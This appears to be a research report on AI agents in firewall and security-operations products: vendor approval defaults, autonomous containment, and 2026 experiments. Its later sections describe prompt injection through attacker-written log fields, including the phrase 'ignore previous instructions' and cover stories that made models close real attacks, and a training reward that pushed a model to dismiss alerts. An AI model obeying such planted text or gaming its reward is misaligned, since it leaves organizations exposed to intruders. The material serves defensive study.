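Product descriptions often conflate three different powers over a network. One is a temporary block, which stops some traffic for a set time without changing the firewall's permanent rules. Darktrace's model can impose a block on its own if the customer has allowed it. An analyst or any software with access to the connector can also impose one.

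A block list lasts longer. An administrator writes one rule that blocks traffic to every address on a list, and the firewall rereads the list at intervals. Adding an address to the list changes what the firewall blocks without anyone editing the rule. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features in May 2026* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Prisma Browser, the company's managed web browser, which checks linked lists on a schedule the customer sets.

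Anyone or anything that can edit the list can therefore block an address. This might be an analyst, a playbook, an AI agent or an outside company that publishes lists of malicious addresses. Unless the list has an expiry rule, an entry stays until someone removes it, and by then a harmless business may be using the address.

Standing policy is the permanent rules for which machines and users may connect to what. Rewriting it is a much greater power than adding to a block list, because a rewrite can open access as well as close it. Firewalls usually apply the first rule that matches a connection, so one new rule can change the effect of every rule below it. On the firewalls covered by Cisco's *Requirements and prerequisites for deployment management*, only people with Administrator, Network Admin or Security Approver privileges can deploy changes, and they can compare the new policy with the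 current one first.

A Cisco firewall can thus enforce a Darktrace block that no person approved, while a permanent change to its rules still goes through a privileged administrator. This division is reasonable if the blocks expire, but it means less if an automated system can keep adding permanent entries to a block list.

### What firewall vendors let their AI agents change

Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Check Point and Fortinet now offer AI agents or assistants for managing firewalls. None documents a product that, by default, rewrites standing policy without human involvement. Fortinet rules this out and Cisco requires review, while Palo Alto Networks and Check Point allow more autonomy and don't state their default settings.

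FortiAI, the assistant in Fortinet's central management product, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and can draft, edit and roll back firewall policies. Fortinet's *FortiAI on FortiManager 1.1 AI Transparency Notes* (2026) describes it as "not an autonomous agent" and states that a user must explicitly confirm every change to the management system's data. A customer can give at most three administrators access to FortiAI, and the software checks the user's permissions each time the model calls a tool.

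Fortinet's launch publicity sounded quite different from the technical notes, which are the better guide to what the product does. Help Net Security's *Fortinet unveils FortiAI innovations enhancing threat protection and security operations* relayed a promise of policy updates and repairs "without human intervention". This may have meant that an administrator makes the request and the software does the intermediate work.

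Cisco similarly requires an administrator's approval before its assistant for Secure Access, a cloud service that controls users' connections, can add a rule, according to Cisco's *Safeguards* (2025). Any rule the assistant creates also starts out disabled, so approving one by mistake doesn't immediately affect traffic.

In September 2026 Cisco introduced Agent Workforce, a group of agents in its firewall management service. Cisco's *AgenticOps for security management* advertises an agent that turns plain-language requests into "ready-to-review" firewall policy, but *Available agents in Agent Workforce* lists only agents for VPN faults, unusually large traffic flows and questions about the firewalls. Cisco's *Limitations and considerations* says that people must always review AI-generated fixes before deploying them. This instruction to customers is a weaker safeguard than a technical barrier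 like the one in Secure Access.

Cisco's *From AIOps to AgenticOps* anticipates agents that go beyond recommendations and act autonomously. Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro told TFiR that customers already set how much authority an agent has for each type of event in network operations. For example, he said an agent might automatically fix a simple mismatch in network settings but should only diagnose a high-risk fault.

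Palo Alto Networks goes further toward autonomy in firewall management. *Scale Network Security beyond Human Limits* (Ranjit, Ramkumar and Kumar, 2026) announced agents that can plan and carry out policy changes. Teams can begin by approving each plan, then let the agents do specific, well-understood tasks alone. The announcement suggests starting with health checks and some low-risk fixes, while still requiring approval for sensitive configuration changes. Customers appear to decide which changes count as sensitive.

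When one of these agents acts on an administrator's request, it has only that administrator's permissions. But the agents can also start work on a schedule or when an incident occurs, and Ranjit and colleagues don't explain whose permissions apply then. They say the agents tune themselves through use, so an administrator who lets a task run unattended after months of good results may be trusting an agent that will later behave somewhat differently.

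Futurum Group's *Can Palo Alto’s Agentic NetOps Actually Kill the NOC Ticket?* criticized a related announcement about agents for the networks that link a company's offices. The analyst firm asked what happens when an agent is "confidently wrong" and found no details about the safeguards or how to reverse a change.

Check Point's product is the hardest to classify. *Agentic Network Security Orchestration* says that routine operations run autonomously and high-impact changes need human approval, but it defines neither category. Deleting an apparently unused rule could count as either. The same page says that the product recommends ways to tighten loose rules, whereas IT Security Guru (2026) reports that it makes these changes autonomously. If IT Security Guru is right, the agent already changes standing policy by itself in at least some cases. A buyer would need to see the product's settings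 to find out.

### Why a wrong rule is hard to find and undo

When software wrongly isolates a laptop, the owner usually notices within minutes, and an analyst can release it from the console. A wrong firewall rule may affect an application elsewhere in the company, and its users get no sign that a firewall is responsible. Ranjit and colleagues give the example of an employee who suddenly can't open an important application. The cause could be the employee's account, the computer, the application's policy, a VPN tunnel, routing or a faulty device.

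The failure may also come long after the change. If a rule blocks a connection that a company uses only for its quarterly accounts, nobody may notice for nearly three months. By then administrators may have made dozens of other changes, and restoring the old configuration would undo those too. A rule that allows too much is even harder to notice, because everything keeps working.

Many firewalls are already poorly maintained. FireMon, which sells software for managing firewall rules, reports from its own data that 69% of rules are unused, 45% lack an owner or documentation, and 17% are redundant or never take effect because an earlier rule catches the same traffic. FireMon has an interest in making the problem look large, but Cisco also describes companies where the administrator who wrote the rules has left and nobody wants to risk changing them. ChannelDrive's *Check Point Unveils Agentic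 Network Security Orchestration Platform* repeats Check Point's claim that one change request can take two to four weeks and then break something else.

This is a good reason to have AI examine old rules, but it also makes unattended deletion dangerous. A rule that lets a backup data center take over after a fire, for example, will look unused until it is needed. The cleanup tool described in Palo Alto Networks' *New NetSec Platform Features on Strata Cloud Manager (February 2026)* (2026) finds rules that no traffic has triggered, but an administrator chooses which ones to fix, and the changes go into a draft configuration first.

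Simulation can catch some errors before they reach the network. Cisco advertises tests of each change against real traffic patterns, and in September 2026 it added a tool for analyzing the impact of policy changes. But a traffic test can miss errors that affect only traffic it doesn't include. A month of recorded traffic, for example, would probably contain the payroll run but not the annual audit or the switch to the backup data center.

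## Default permissions in agentic security products, 2024 to 2026

Firewall vendors mostly require an administrator to approve their AI agents' changes to permanent rules. Vendors of SOC software differ considerably on whether AI can isolate computers and shut down accounts without approval. Some products only recommend responses until the customer builds or enables automated ones. In others, mainly services in which the vendor's staff monitor the customer's systems, the AI acts on its own from the first day.

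The AI assistants common in 2024 mainly answered analysts' questions. Microsoft still describes its Security Copilot as a chat interface, "AI that assists", and contrasts it with Microsoft Perception, its newer system of cooperating agents, which it calls "AI that acts". *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne among the other large vendors with agentic security products. Montenegro, an analyst at Futurum Group, expects customers to take such agents for granted soon. A product's name is a poor guide to how much its agents may do without asking permission.

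### Agents that investigate and recommend

In February 2025, CrowdStrike released Charlotte AI Detection Triage, which examines each new alert from a customer's computers. It rates the alert's priority, classifies it as a real threat or a false alarm, and recommends what to do next (CrowdStrike, 2025). The tool has no response authority, so an analyst has to isolate the computer.

Express Computer's *CrowdStrike launches agentic AI w/ 98% accuracy, 40+ hours saved weekly* reports that the agent also closes low-risk alerts. Closing an alert isn't a response action, but an analyst is unlikely to look at an alert once it's closed. An attack that the agent mistakes for a low-risk event could go unnoticed until it causes damage.

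The figure of 40 hours saved a week is based on five minutes of analyst time per alert, or about 480 alerts. Many SOCs leave alerts unread, so analysts might never have spent some of those hours. The 98% figure is how often the agent agreed with the experts in CrowdStrike's managed service, who investigate alerts for customers.

In April, CrowdStrike (2025) announced Charlotte AI Agentic Response, which generates and answers questions about an incident, such as what caused it and which other machines the intruder reached. CrowdStrike now lists it as a Response Agent that "drives investigations with guiding questions and answers". From the name alone, a buyer could easily expect it to isolate computers.

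By September 2026 the agents had come closer to acting. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced investigations in which several agents examine computers, accounts, cloud services and network traffic at the same time. They deliver a verdict and prepare response actions, and an analyst decides whether to use them. The agents share a memory that spans investigations and, according to CrowdStrike, tenants. This should help them recognize attacks seen at other customers, though errors in the memory could presumably spread between customers too.

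Microsoft made Perception generally available in November (Microsoft, 2026). Its red agents look for weaknesses as an attacker would, its blue agents investigate attacks, and its green agents fix problems. The Triage Agent can assess about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, and the Attack Investigation Agent reconstructs what happened and recommends a response, such as containing an account or isolating a device.

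According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026), the Google Security Operations platform uses specialized agents to analyze alerts and investigate threats. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing platform, Cortex AgentiX. Investigation mostly requires permission to read data, so how well a product investigates doesn't determine how much authority its agents have to respond.

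### Switching on automatic response

A CrowdStrike customer can turn a recommendation into an action through Falcon Fusion, the company's tool for building playbooks. Since February 2025, a customer has been able to build a workflow that isolates a computer on the strength of Charlotte AI's verdict. (CrowdStrike's own word for this is "contain".)

Agentic Workflows, also announced in April 2025, lets customers put a language model inside a playbook. The customer chooses the model, writes its instructions, and selects the data it receives. In CrowdStrike's example, a workflow takes a triage result, determines from company policy whether to isolate the device, and then drafts messages to executives, technical staff and customers. An ordinary playbook requires someone to translate the policy into exact conditions. In Agentic Workflows, the model interprets the policy for each case, which handles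 unforeseen cases better but may produce readings the policy's author never intended.

The 98% agreement rate is a poor guide to how often such a workflow would isolate the wrong computer. Suppose 24 of the 480 alerts are real attacks, each on a different computer, and the agent disagrees with the experts on 2% of alerts, or about 10. If all 10 are false alarms that the agent mistakes for attacks, the workflow isolates 34 computers, 10 of them wrongly, for a precision of 71%. If all 10 are attacks that the agent dismisses, every isolation is correct but the agent misses 10 of the 24 attacks. CrowdStrike could truthfully report 98% agreement in both cases, even if its experts were always right.

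SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, announced automatic response for its Purple AI in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, Purple AI investigates an alert and passes its verdict and evidence to a workflow. A language model chooses the next step, and the workflow can then run a "response snippet", a block of actions that the customer's team builds once and reuses. Elastic's fixed workflows are similar.

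SentinelOne says that security teams first decide where the AI may act alone and where it must get approval. Its announcement doesn't include a default setting for customers who make no choice. The company expected to make the new workflow features generally available later that quarter, so at the time, automatic response was less widely available than the investigations it relies on.

Perception's playbooks can also start without an analyst. A customer sets a trigger, and the triage and investigation agents begin work when an incident meets it. This unattended investigation can save a lot of time without changing anything on the network.

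The green agents have more powerful tools. Clubic's *Microsoft dévoile Perception, son armée d’agents IA* (2026) reports that they can change a firewall rule, close a port, tighten an authorization check or prepare a fix in an application's code. Some of these are the standing changes that Fortinet and Cisco reserve for an administrator. Microsoft left autonomous remediation out of the public preview that began in August. Montenegro reported at the time that reversible actions such as isolation would follow later in 2026, while riskier ones such as patching a computer would still need approval. He agreed with this caution, although he thought most of the product's value lay in autonomous action.

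In November the Risk Reduction Agent, one of the green agents, was still in preview. Microsoft was more willing to automate elsewhere in the same product family. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of vulnerability shielding, a Defender feature that protects computers with a known flaw until administrators can patch them. It is on by default and applies its controls without asking during an active attack. Business Standard reports that these controls can include changes to network access and permissions.

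A Microsoft customer can therefore have an AI agent that recommends isolating a server, shielding that automatically restricts the server's network access, and automatic attack disruption that can contain the server. Someone who read only Perception's approval rules would misjudge what Microsoft's software may do unattended in that company.

### Actions that wait for a person

Vendors generally require approval for serious actions, but they don't always say which actions are serious. Microsoft promises approval before "critical actions" in one place on its Perception product page and for "high-impact actions" in another, and defines neither term. Business Standard reports both that teams must approve high-impact actions and that those teams decide which actions need approval. If both are true, the guarantee depends heavily on how each customer defines "high-impact".

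The definition is difficult because isolating a busy server is much more serious than isolating a receptionist's laptop. The customer needs a rule based on both the action and the target, and an accurate inventory to apply it to.

According to United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), Perception records each agent's activity in a session, where a human approver can review the agent's reasoning, approve or reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative, or stop the session. The article credits Microsoft with documenting these controls but raises the question of what rollback mechanisms exist when an agent is wrong. It was written in August, days after the preview opened, so it couldn't draw on any record of how the controls work in practice.

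According to a November announcement (CrowdStrike, 2026), CrowdStrike's agents pause and request approval before using a sensitive tool. An analyst can approve the request, reject it with a written reason, or inspect everything the agent has done so far. Analysts can also stop an agent in the middle of a task. Customers set the level of autonomy for each agent, workflow and application, from human approval to fully autonomous execution.

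A check on individual tool calls can miss the combined effect of many small actions. If a customer considers signing out one user harmless and doesn't require approval for it, an agent could sign out every employee, one at a time, without approval. Enriquez's proposal for system-wide limits on automatic defenses would address this. CrowdStrike planned to extend approvals to whole agents, applications and workflows by the end of 2026. An analyst could then consider a job before it starts, but the approval wouldn't cap how many accounts the job affects.

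### What "bounded autonomy" means in practice

CrowdStrike uses the term "bounded autonomy" for AI that acts only within limits the security team has set. Its 2025 data sheet, *Charlotte AI*, says that users define what the software automates, when, and under what conditions. In the product, these limits are ordinary settings, including what starts the agent, which tools it has, and where it must stop for approval.

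For example, an administrator might let a workflow start only on high-priority alerts from laptops, make isolation the model's only response tool, and require approval before it isolates the laptop of anyone in the finance department. The model then can't disable an account, however strong the evidence, because the workflow has no tool for it. But "bounded" autonomy doesn't imply narrow limits, since the term would also cover an agent that another customer allows to isolate any computer at any hour.

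The permissions of the account an agent works under also limit what it can do. If the account lacks permission to disable users, the agent can't disable them even with the right tool and an analyst's approval. When the account has very broad permissions, only the workflow settings restrict the agent, so a mistake in those settings matters much more.

When setting up Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, a Security Copilot agent that assesses suspicious emails, an administrator can create a new identity for the agent or connect an existing user's account. Microsoft's instructions recommend the new identity because its access is easier to limit and manage. An agent running under an employee's account could use whatever rights that employee has accumulated, and anyone reading the logs would have trouble separating the agent's actions from the employee's.

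Different people may also control different parts of the setup. According to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, a Global Administrator must approve the permissions of an agent built by another company if it uses data from Microsoft's products. Other staff then choose the agent's identity and trigger, so the administrator might approve the access without knowing how often the agent will run. Microsoft's own Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent requires the less powerful Security Administrator role and runs on a schedule or on request.

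Charlotte AI follows the access controls of CrowdStrike's platform, so its actions should match the user's permissions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a similar rule for companies' AI agents in October 2026. Under the rule, an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs and can't gain authority that its user lacks. Microsoft also announced Guardian Agents, which recommend or apply containment when another agent misbehaves. Limiting an agent to its user's authority gives much less protection when the user is a Global Administrator than when the user is a junior analyst, so an administrator's agent has to be constrained mainly by the restriction to its current task.

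### Managed services that act for the customer

Many companies can't staff a SOC overnight, so they hire a managed detection and response service. These services have more reason to let software act alone, because the customer may not respond to an alert until morning.

Pondurance, which sells managed detection and response (MDR) to mid-sized organizations, announced a version run by its Kanati AI system in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* reports that Pondurance configures Kanati to detect, analyze and contain threats autonomously. The service therefore responds unattended by default, whereas Charlotte AI customers have to build that capability themselves.

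When Kanati finds strong evidence that someone has taken over an account, it can end the user's sessions in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace and cancel the tokens that keep the user and connected applications signed in. It can also reset the password and, where the customer's policy permits, make the user register again for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. If Kanati forces a new registration before changing the password, an intruder who knows the password might register their own phone before the user does.

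In riskier cases, Kanati can restrict or suspend the account until an analyst reviews it. It can also isolate computers through EDR products from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne or Microsoft. A company could therefore choose cautious settings in its EDR product and still have an outside AI system isolate computers through it.

When Kanati takes a containment action, Pondurance informs the customer by phone, email, message or ticket. Notification lets the customer catch a mistake early, but only after the software has acted. Pondurance claims that the service cuts the time from detection to containment by 90%. The announcement gives no baseline, so the cut could be from ten hours to one hour, or from ten minutes to one minute.

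Blackpoint Cyber released a comparable agent in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*, the agent contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at its fastest. The average is close to the 128 seconds that Defender needed to isolate the computer at QNET. Blackpoint trained the agent on several years of its own analysts' decisions, evidence from hundreds of breaches, and data from nearly a million accounts. Blackpoint says the agent acts alone only on high-confidence threats, but the announcement doesn't give the confidence threshold or a precision figure.

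Blackpoint's own SOC staff set the limits on what the agent may do. They have probably seen far more account takeovers than a typical customer has, so they may well choose better limits. But they know less about the customer's business, such as which account sends the monthly payroll. STF Consulting, a Blackpoint customer quoted in the announcement, protects its own clients. An employee of one of those clients could lose access to email because of a limit that neither their employer nor STF Consulting chose.

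### Documented defaults and reversal

The table lists what each product does according to its vendor's published description. The entries for Purple AI, Kanati and Blackpoint are based on company announcements, which are weaker evidence than setup instructions because they rarely cover exceptions.

| Product and date | Available actions | Default scope | Approval rule | Reversal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
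| Charlotte AI Detection Triage, February 2025 | Classify alerts, recommend a response, close low-risk alerts | Triage only | An analyst or a customer-built workflow starts any response | No response action to reverse | CrowdStrike; Express Computer |
| Charlotte AI workflows and agents, April 2025 to November 2026 | Isolation and other actions the customer adds | No automatic response until the customer builds it | Customer sets the level; sensitive tools pause for approval | Analysts can stop a running agent | CrowdStrike; CrowdStrike |
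| Purple AI, August 2026 | Response actions in customer workflows | Not stated in the announcement | Customer decides where the AI stops for approval | Customer's team can override each action | Help Net Security |
| Microsoft Perception, November 2026 | Investigate, recommend containment, fix weaknesses | Minimal access rights; the investigation agent recommends | Approval before "critical actions" | Raised as an open question in August 2026 | Microsoft; Microsoft; United Nations University |
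| Defender vulnerability shielding, preview November 2026 | Temporary limits on vulnerable systems | On, and autonomous during an attack | None during an active attack | Protection is temporary | Microsoft |
| Pondurance Kanati, March 2026 | End sessions, cancel tokens, suspend accounts, isolate computers | Autonomous response | None beforehand for high-confidence threats | Analyst reviews suspended accounts | Help Net Security |
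| Blackpoint AI SOC Agent, July 2026 | Contain Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts | Autonomous for high-confidence threats | Blackpoint's SOC sets the limits | Not stated in the announcement | Help Net Security |

The products are weakest at reversing actions. SentinelOne promises that customers can override every action, but some actions, such as ending a process, cannot really be undone. It is also unclear what happens to the completed steps when someone stops a Charlotte AI agent mid-task. If the agent has isolated six computers out of ten, someone presumably has to find and release those six.

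### One stolen account in two products

Suppose an intruder steals an accountant's Microsoft 365 session and starts reading her email at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Her company uses Perception, has set a trigger for its investigation playbooks, and requires approval before containing an account. Defender's automatic attack disruption might contain the account first, but in this example it doesn't have enough evidence to act.

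The Triage Agent assesses the alert and decides that the threat looks real. The Attack Investigation Agent then traces what the intruder has opened and recommends containing the account. A person reviews that recommendation before the company cuts off any access. The intruder might lose access within minutes if an analyst is on duty, but if the first analyst arrives at nine on Monday, the intruder has had 55 hours in the mailbox, even though the agents' report was ready for most of that time.

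At a company that uses Kanati, the software ends the accountant's sessions, cancels her tokens and suspends her account. The company's security contact gets a phone call explaining what has happened. People get involved only after the response, to check whether it was correct and restore the accountant's access. Even then, the intruder may keep some access until the access tokens already issued expire.

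The first company's approach works better if the accountant is traveling and has signed in herself through an unfamiliar network. An analyst there can call her and reject the recommendation, and she keeps her access throughout. At the second company, she loses access to her email and files until an analyst reviews the case. That might be a minor annoyance on an ordinary Saturday but a serious problem the night before a tax deadline.

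Microsoft cites a recent series of phishing attacks to argue for faster response. In 2025, a campaign using EvilTokens, a rentable phishing kit, took about fourteen days. Microsoft later observed comparable activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If attackers had taken over even 1% of those users' accounts, analysts would have had 30 containment requests to approve in that time. A well-equipped SOC with no other work could perhaps manage that, but a company with no analysts on shift could not.

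### How many organizations use this authority

Vendors publish much more about how many customers run their agents than about how many let the agents respond. SentinelOne reported in August 2026 that Purple AI carried out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and that over a third of eligible customers were running the feature, which had been in customers' systems only since June. An investigation can end with a closed alert, a recommendation to an analyst or an automatic response, and SentinelOne didn't publish the number of automatic responses.

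The company also said that Purple AI had investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts in a single recent weekend. At 8,500 a day, the total would have been about 17,000. Weekends may be much quieter, that weekend may have come before use grew, or the two figures may measure different things.

Montenegro cites a January 2026 survey by ETR, a technology research firm, in which roughly half the enterprises were buying or piloting Microsoft's Security Copilot. This shows interest in AI for security work, but Security Copilot is mainly an assistant, and a company running a pilot may not have let it make any changes.

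In Vectra AI's 2026 survey, about 43% of the teams using AI let it carry out at least low-risk actions alone. That figure could include teams that only let AI add suspicious addresses to a block list, so the share that lets it isolate a server is probably well below 43%.

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked 418 IT and security professionals what their organizations do when an AI agent acts outside its job. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports that 11% said they block the agent automatically, 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% just log it.

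These answers are about stopping AI, and the software that stops it might follow a simple rule without using AI, so they don't measure how many organizations let AI contain an intruder. They do suggest that many organizations are reluctant to let software block anything by itself, even when the target is another program and a mistaken block would usually interrupt a task without locking out an employee.

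## Experiments with language-model agents that choose response actions

Vendors publish very little about how often their AI agents isolate the wrong computer or dismiss a real attack. Several research papers from 2026 measured such errors. None reports a model isolating computers at a working company, and the researchers mostly tested software they had built themselves.

### Faster containment of fewer attacks

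In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) directly compared human and automatic response using a simulated company of 200 people, which he modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation generates about 415,000 log events a day, including attacks and harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. Because the simulator creates every attack, Canale knows which alerts are real.

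The response test used a two-day run with 73 attacks. Ordinary detection software combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and context such as the person's role and usual hours. It classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence level.

Canale simulated three response policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert after a delay based on working hours. Under the second, the software isolated the suspect immediately if the model's verdict was "malicious" with confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and passed everything else to a person. The third policy raised the threshold for automatic action to 0.95.

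Human review contained 32 of the 73 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment at 0.8 was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes, and required only 6 reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks.

The detection software found only 39 of the 73 attacks, and neither policy could contain an undetected attack. People contained 32 of the 39. The automatic policy did worse mainly because the model classified real attacks as benign, and the software then closed the alerts before anyone saw them. When Canale tested two Google models on the same run, Gemini 4 left 12 of the 39 detected attacks without an open alert, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left 17. The 8.9-minute median covers only the attacks that the software contained, not the ones it dismissed.

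The comparison may make the human reviewers look better than they would be in practice. Canale describes a delay for them but no mistakes, whereas real analysts ignore some alerts and misjudge others.

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity, and once isolated an engineer's computer during an incident. The stricter policy took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful, so the share of wrongful actions fell from 12.5% to about 9%. Canale seems to have scored a day and a half of activity, which would mean about three wrongful actions under the automatic policy and two under the stricter one. A difference of one is too small to show that the stricter threshold helps. A stricter threshold for isolating computers also doesn't help against an attack that the model has already called benign.

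A confidence threshold is useful only if the model is right more often when its stated confidence is higher. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. A small model that Canale trained on past alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so any threshold would accept either all of its verdicts or none.

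Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained the small model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it for review earned 0, while closing a real attack cost 1 point and sending it for review earned 0.5. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are:

Close: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

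Review: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more reward whenever the probability that it is an attack is below 0.4. A model that maximizes this reward would therefore dismiss an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack, which few analysts would do. In six training runs, the share of alerts about unfamiliar attack types that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but couldn't confirm it, and a penalty five times larger gave mixed results.

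He recommends limiting which alerts the model may close. In his preferred design, the riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, detection found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new runs, it lost four attacks.

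The detection software found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other types. This is a larger weakness, and no response policy can fix it. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would cause little disruption.

### Checking response plans against rules

Fixed rules can also check the response itself before anyone carries it out. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from an anonymous financial-sector SOC. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two plans per incident, one with the response rules in the prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total. The models could only propose actions, not execute them.

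Each plan is a list drawn from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address, and restoring a computer. A verifier, ordinary code with no language model, then repairs the plan. It adds any missing mandatory action, then checks the order, because restoring a computer before collecting evidence can destroy the evidence. It then removes any isolation or restoration that has no recorded approval.

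If a plan consists only of restoring a computer, the verifier adds evidence collection before that step, deletes the unapproved restoration, and logs both changes. The same plan always gets the same result, so an auditor can repeat the check. The verifier can also hold an unapproved action until a person decides on it, but in the main experiment it deleted such actions.

The verifier removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and changed 56% of the plans. Putting the rules in the prompt didn't reliably reduce violations. The share of GPT-5.2's plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 36% to 87%. Barbieri and colleagues don't claim to know why. Perhaps the rules about restoring computers made the model more likely to suggest restoring them.

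The paper also reports that the analysts' own responses broke no rules and that the verifier never removed a step the analysts had taken. The first result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had no approval logs and inferred the analysts' approvals from the type of task. The second is also weaker than it sounds. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so deleting one could never remove a step they had taken. The verifier also deleted 35 isolations, the same number that the models had proposed and the analysts had not carried out.

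The verifier checks only the names of actions, not whether they suit the incident, so it would miss a plan to isolate the wrong computer. No rule covered blocking outside addresses, so it let through 90 such blocks that the analysts hadn't made. The models also left out 515 password resets that the analysts had done, and the verifier restored none of them because no rule required them. A plan could therefore pass every check and still leave an intruder with a working administrator password.

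It also can't detect permission that a supervisor gave by phone. None of the 200 incidents triggered the rules on missing actions or ordering, so the main results reflect only the approval check.

### Prompt injection through logs

Attackers can write some of the text that ends up in security logs, such as a program's file name, the browser description sent to a website, or the reason given in a request for emergency access. They can use this text for prompt injection, the placing of text in data to change the behavior of a language model that reads it.

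In a SOC, the attacker might want the model to dismiss a real attack or act against a harmless computer. Tricking it into acting against a harmless computer would resemble the deliberate lockout in the SANS paper, but the attacker might need only a few lines of text.

Canale tested whether injected text could make a model dismiss an attack. Fixed commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked. Even when he put them in every field the attacker could write to, flash-lite closed only one attack and Gemini 4 closed none.

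He then used a second language model as the attacker. It wrote text, saw the verdict, and tried again. The table shows how often it succeeded, excluding attacks that the defending model had already closed without any injected text.

| Defending model | Closed without injection | Success on first attempt | Success after all attempts | Success with limits on closing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 attacks | 22% | 56% after eight | 30% after eight |
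| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 attacks | 17% | 17% after four | 8% after four |

The successful texts were cover stories. In one, the program's path included a ticket number and a statement that the engineering team had authorized a debugging session. Telling a model to treat log text as data doesn't help much against cover stories, because they contain no instructions for the model to ignore. Canale cites a similar result by Pandey and Bhujang, who found that manipulating context succeeded against an AI-assisted SOC when direct commands failed.

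These success rates come from small samples, and the 17% for Gemini 4 is 4 attacks out of 24. The attacker also saw every verdict, which a real intruder would usually have to guess. The model labeled the activity malicious in most attempts, so repeated probing could expose the intruder.

Canale's full design resisted the attacker better. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because every attack left at least one alert that the injected text didn't reach.

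### Choosing from a closed list of actions

If some injected text will always get through, a designer can limit what the model can do afterwards. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. SIEM and XDR products gather security data from across an organization, and NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for screening what enters and leaves a language model.

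The model chooses an intent from a fixed list: block an address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a prepared template. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block. Separate code then builds the command from a template for the computer's operating system, much as Elastic's fixed workflows do.

Before the command runs, the code checks that the target has the right format, that the command uses only approved programs, and that it contains no characters that could add a second command. The system also caps the number of actions in each cycle and waits before acting on the same target again.

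An attacker therefore can't use the model to run their own commands, but could still influence which listed action it chooses. If injected text causes the model to block the payroll provider's address, the address is valid and the command passes every check. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intent and target remains open to attack.

One experiment tried to reduce the risk of attackers manipulating an agent through instructions placed in log entries. A separate model call checked each entry for such instructions before the main model processed it. In a test on 200 adversarial inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines, this screening raised the share of adversarial inputs detected from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is tolerable for an analyst waiting for a recommendation but too slow for checking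 logins as they happen.

These rates measure detection, not attack success, and the 5.5% of inputs that got through might not have changed the model's choice. The researchers took the test inputs from public collections of prompts designed to get harmful behavior from chatbots and wrapped them in log formats. Canale's cover stories would probably be harder to catch because they read like normal business.

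In a live test, the researchers sent 54 alerts through the system in manual-only mode, so it carried out none of the 41 actions the model proposed. In response to a password-guessing attack, the model proposed 36 blocks, all against the right address. It also proposed ending a process but took the wrong target from the alert. The researchers say the format check would have rejected this proposal.

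The other four proposals came from alerts about a stolen account. In each, the model proposed blocking the attacker's address rather than disabling the account. The paper treats this as a contained failure because blocking an address is on the approved list. But an intruder who still has the password could return from another address, so limiting the model to approved actions made its choice safe to run but did not make it effective.

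Three of the four researchers work at Clone Systems, a company in Cyprus, and the paper evaluates their own design.

### Different divisions of work

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let software carry out the model's decisions, but only on a test network. Each agent has a file listing the actions it may request. The surrounding software rejects any report that lacks the required fields or requests an unlisted action.

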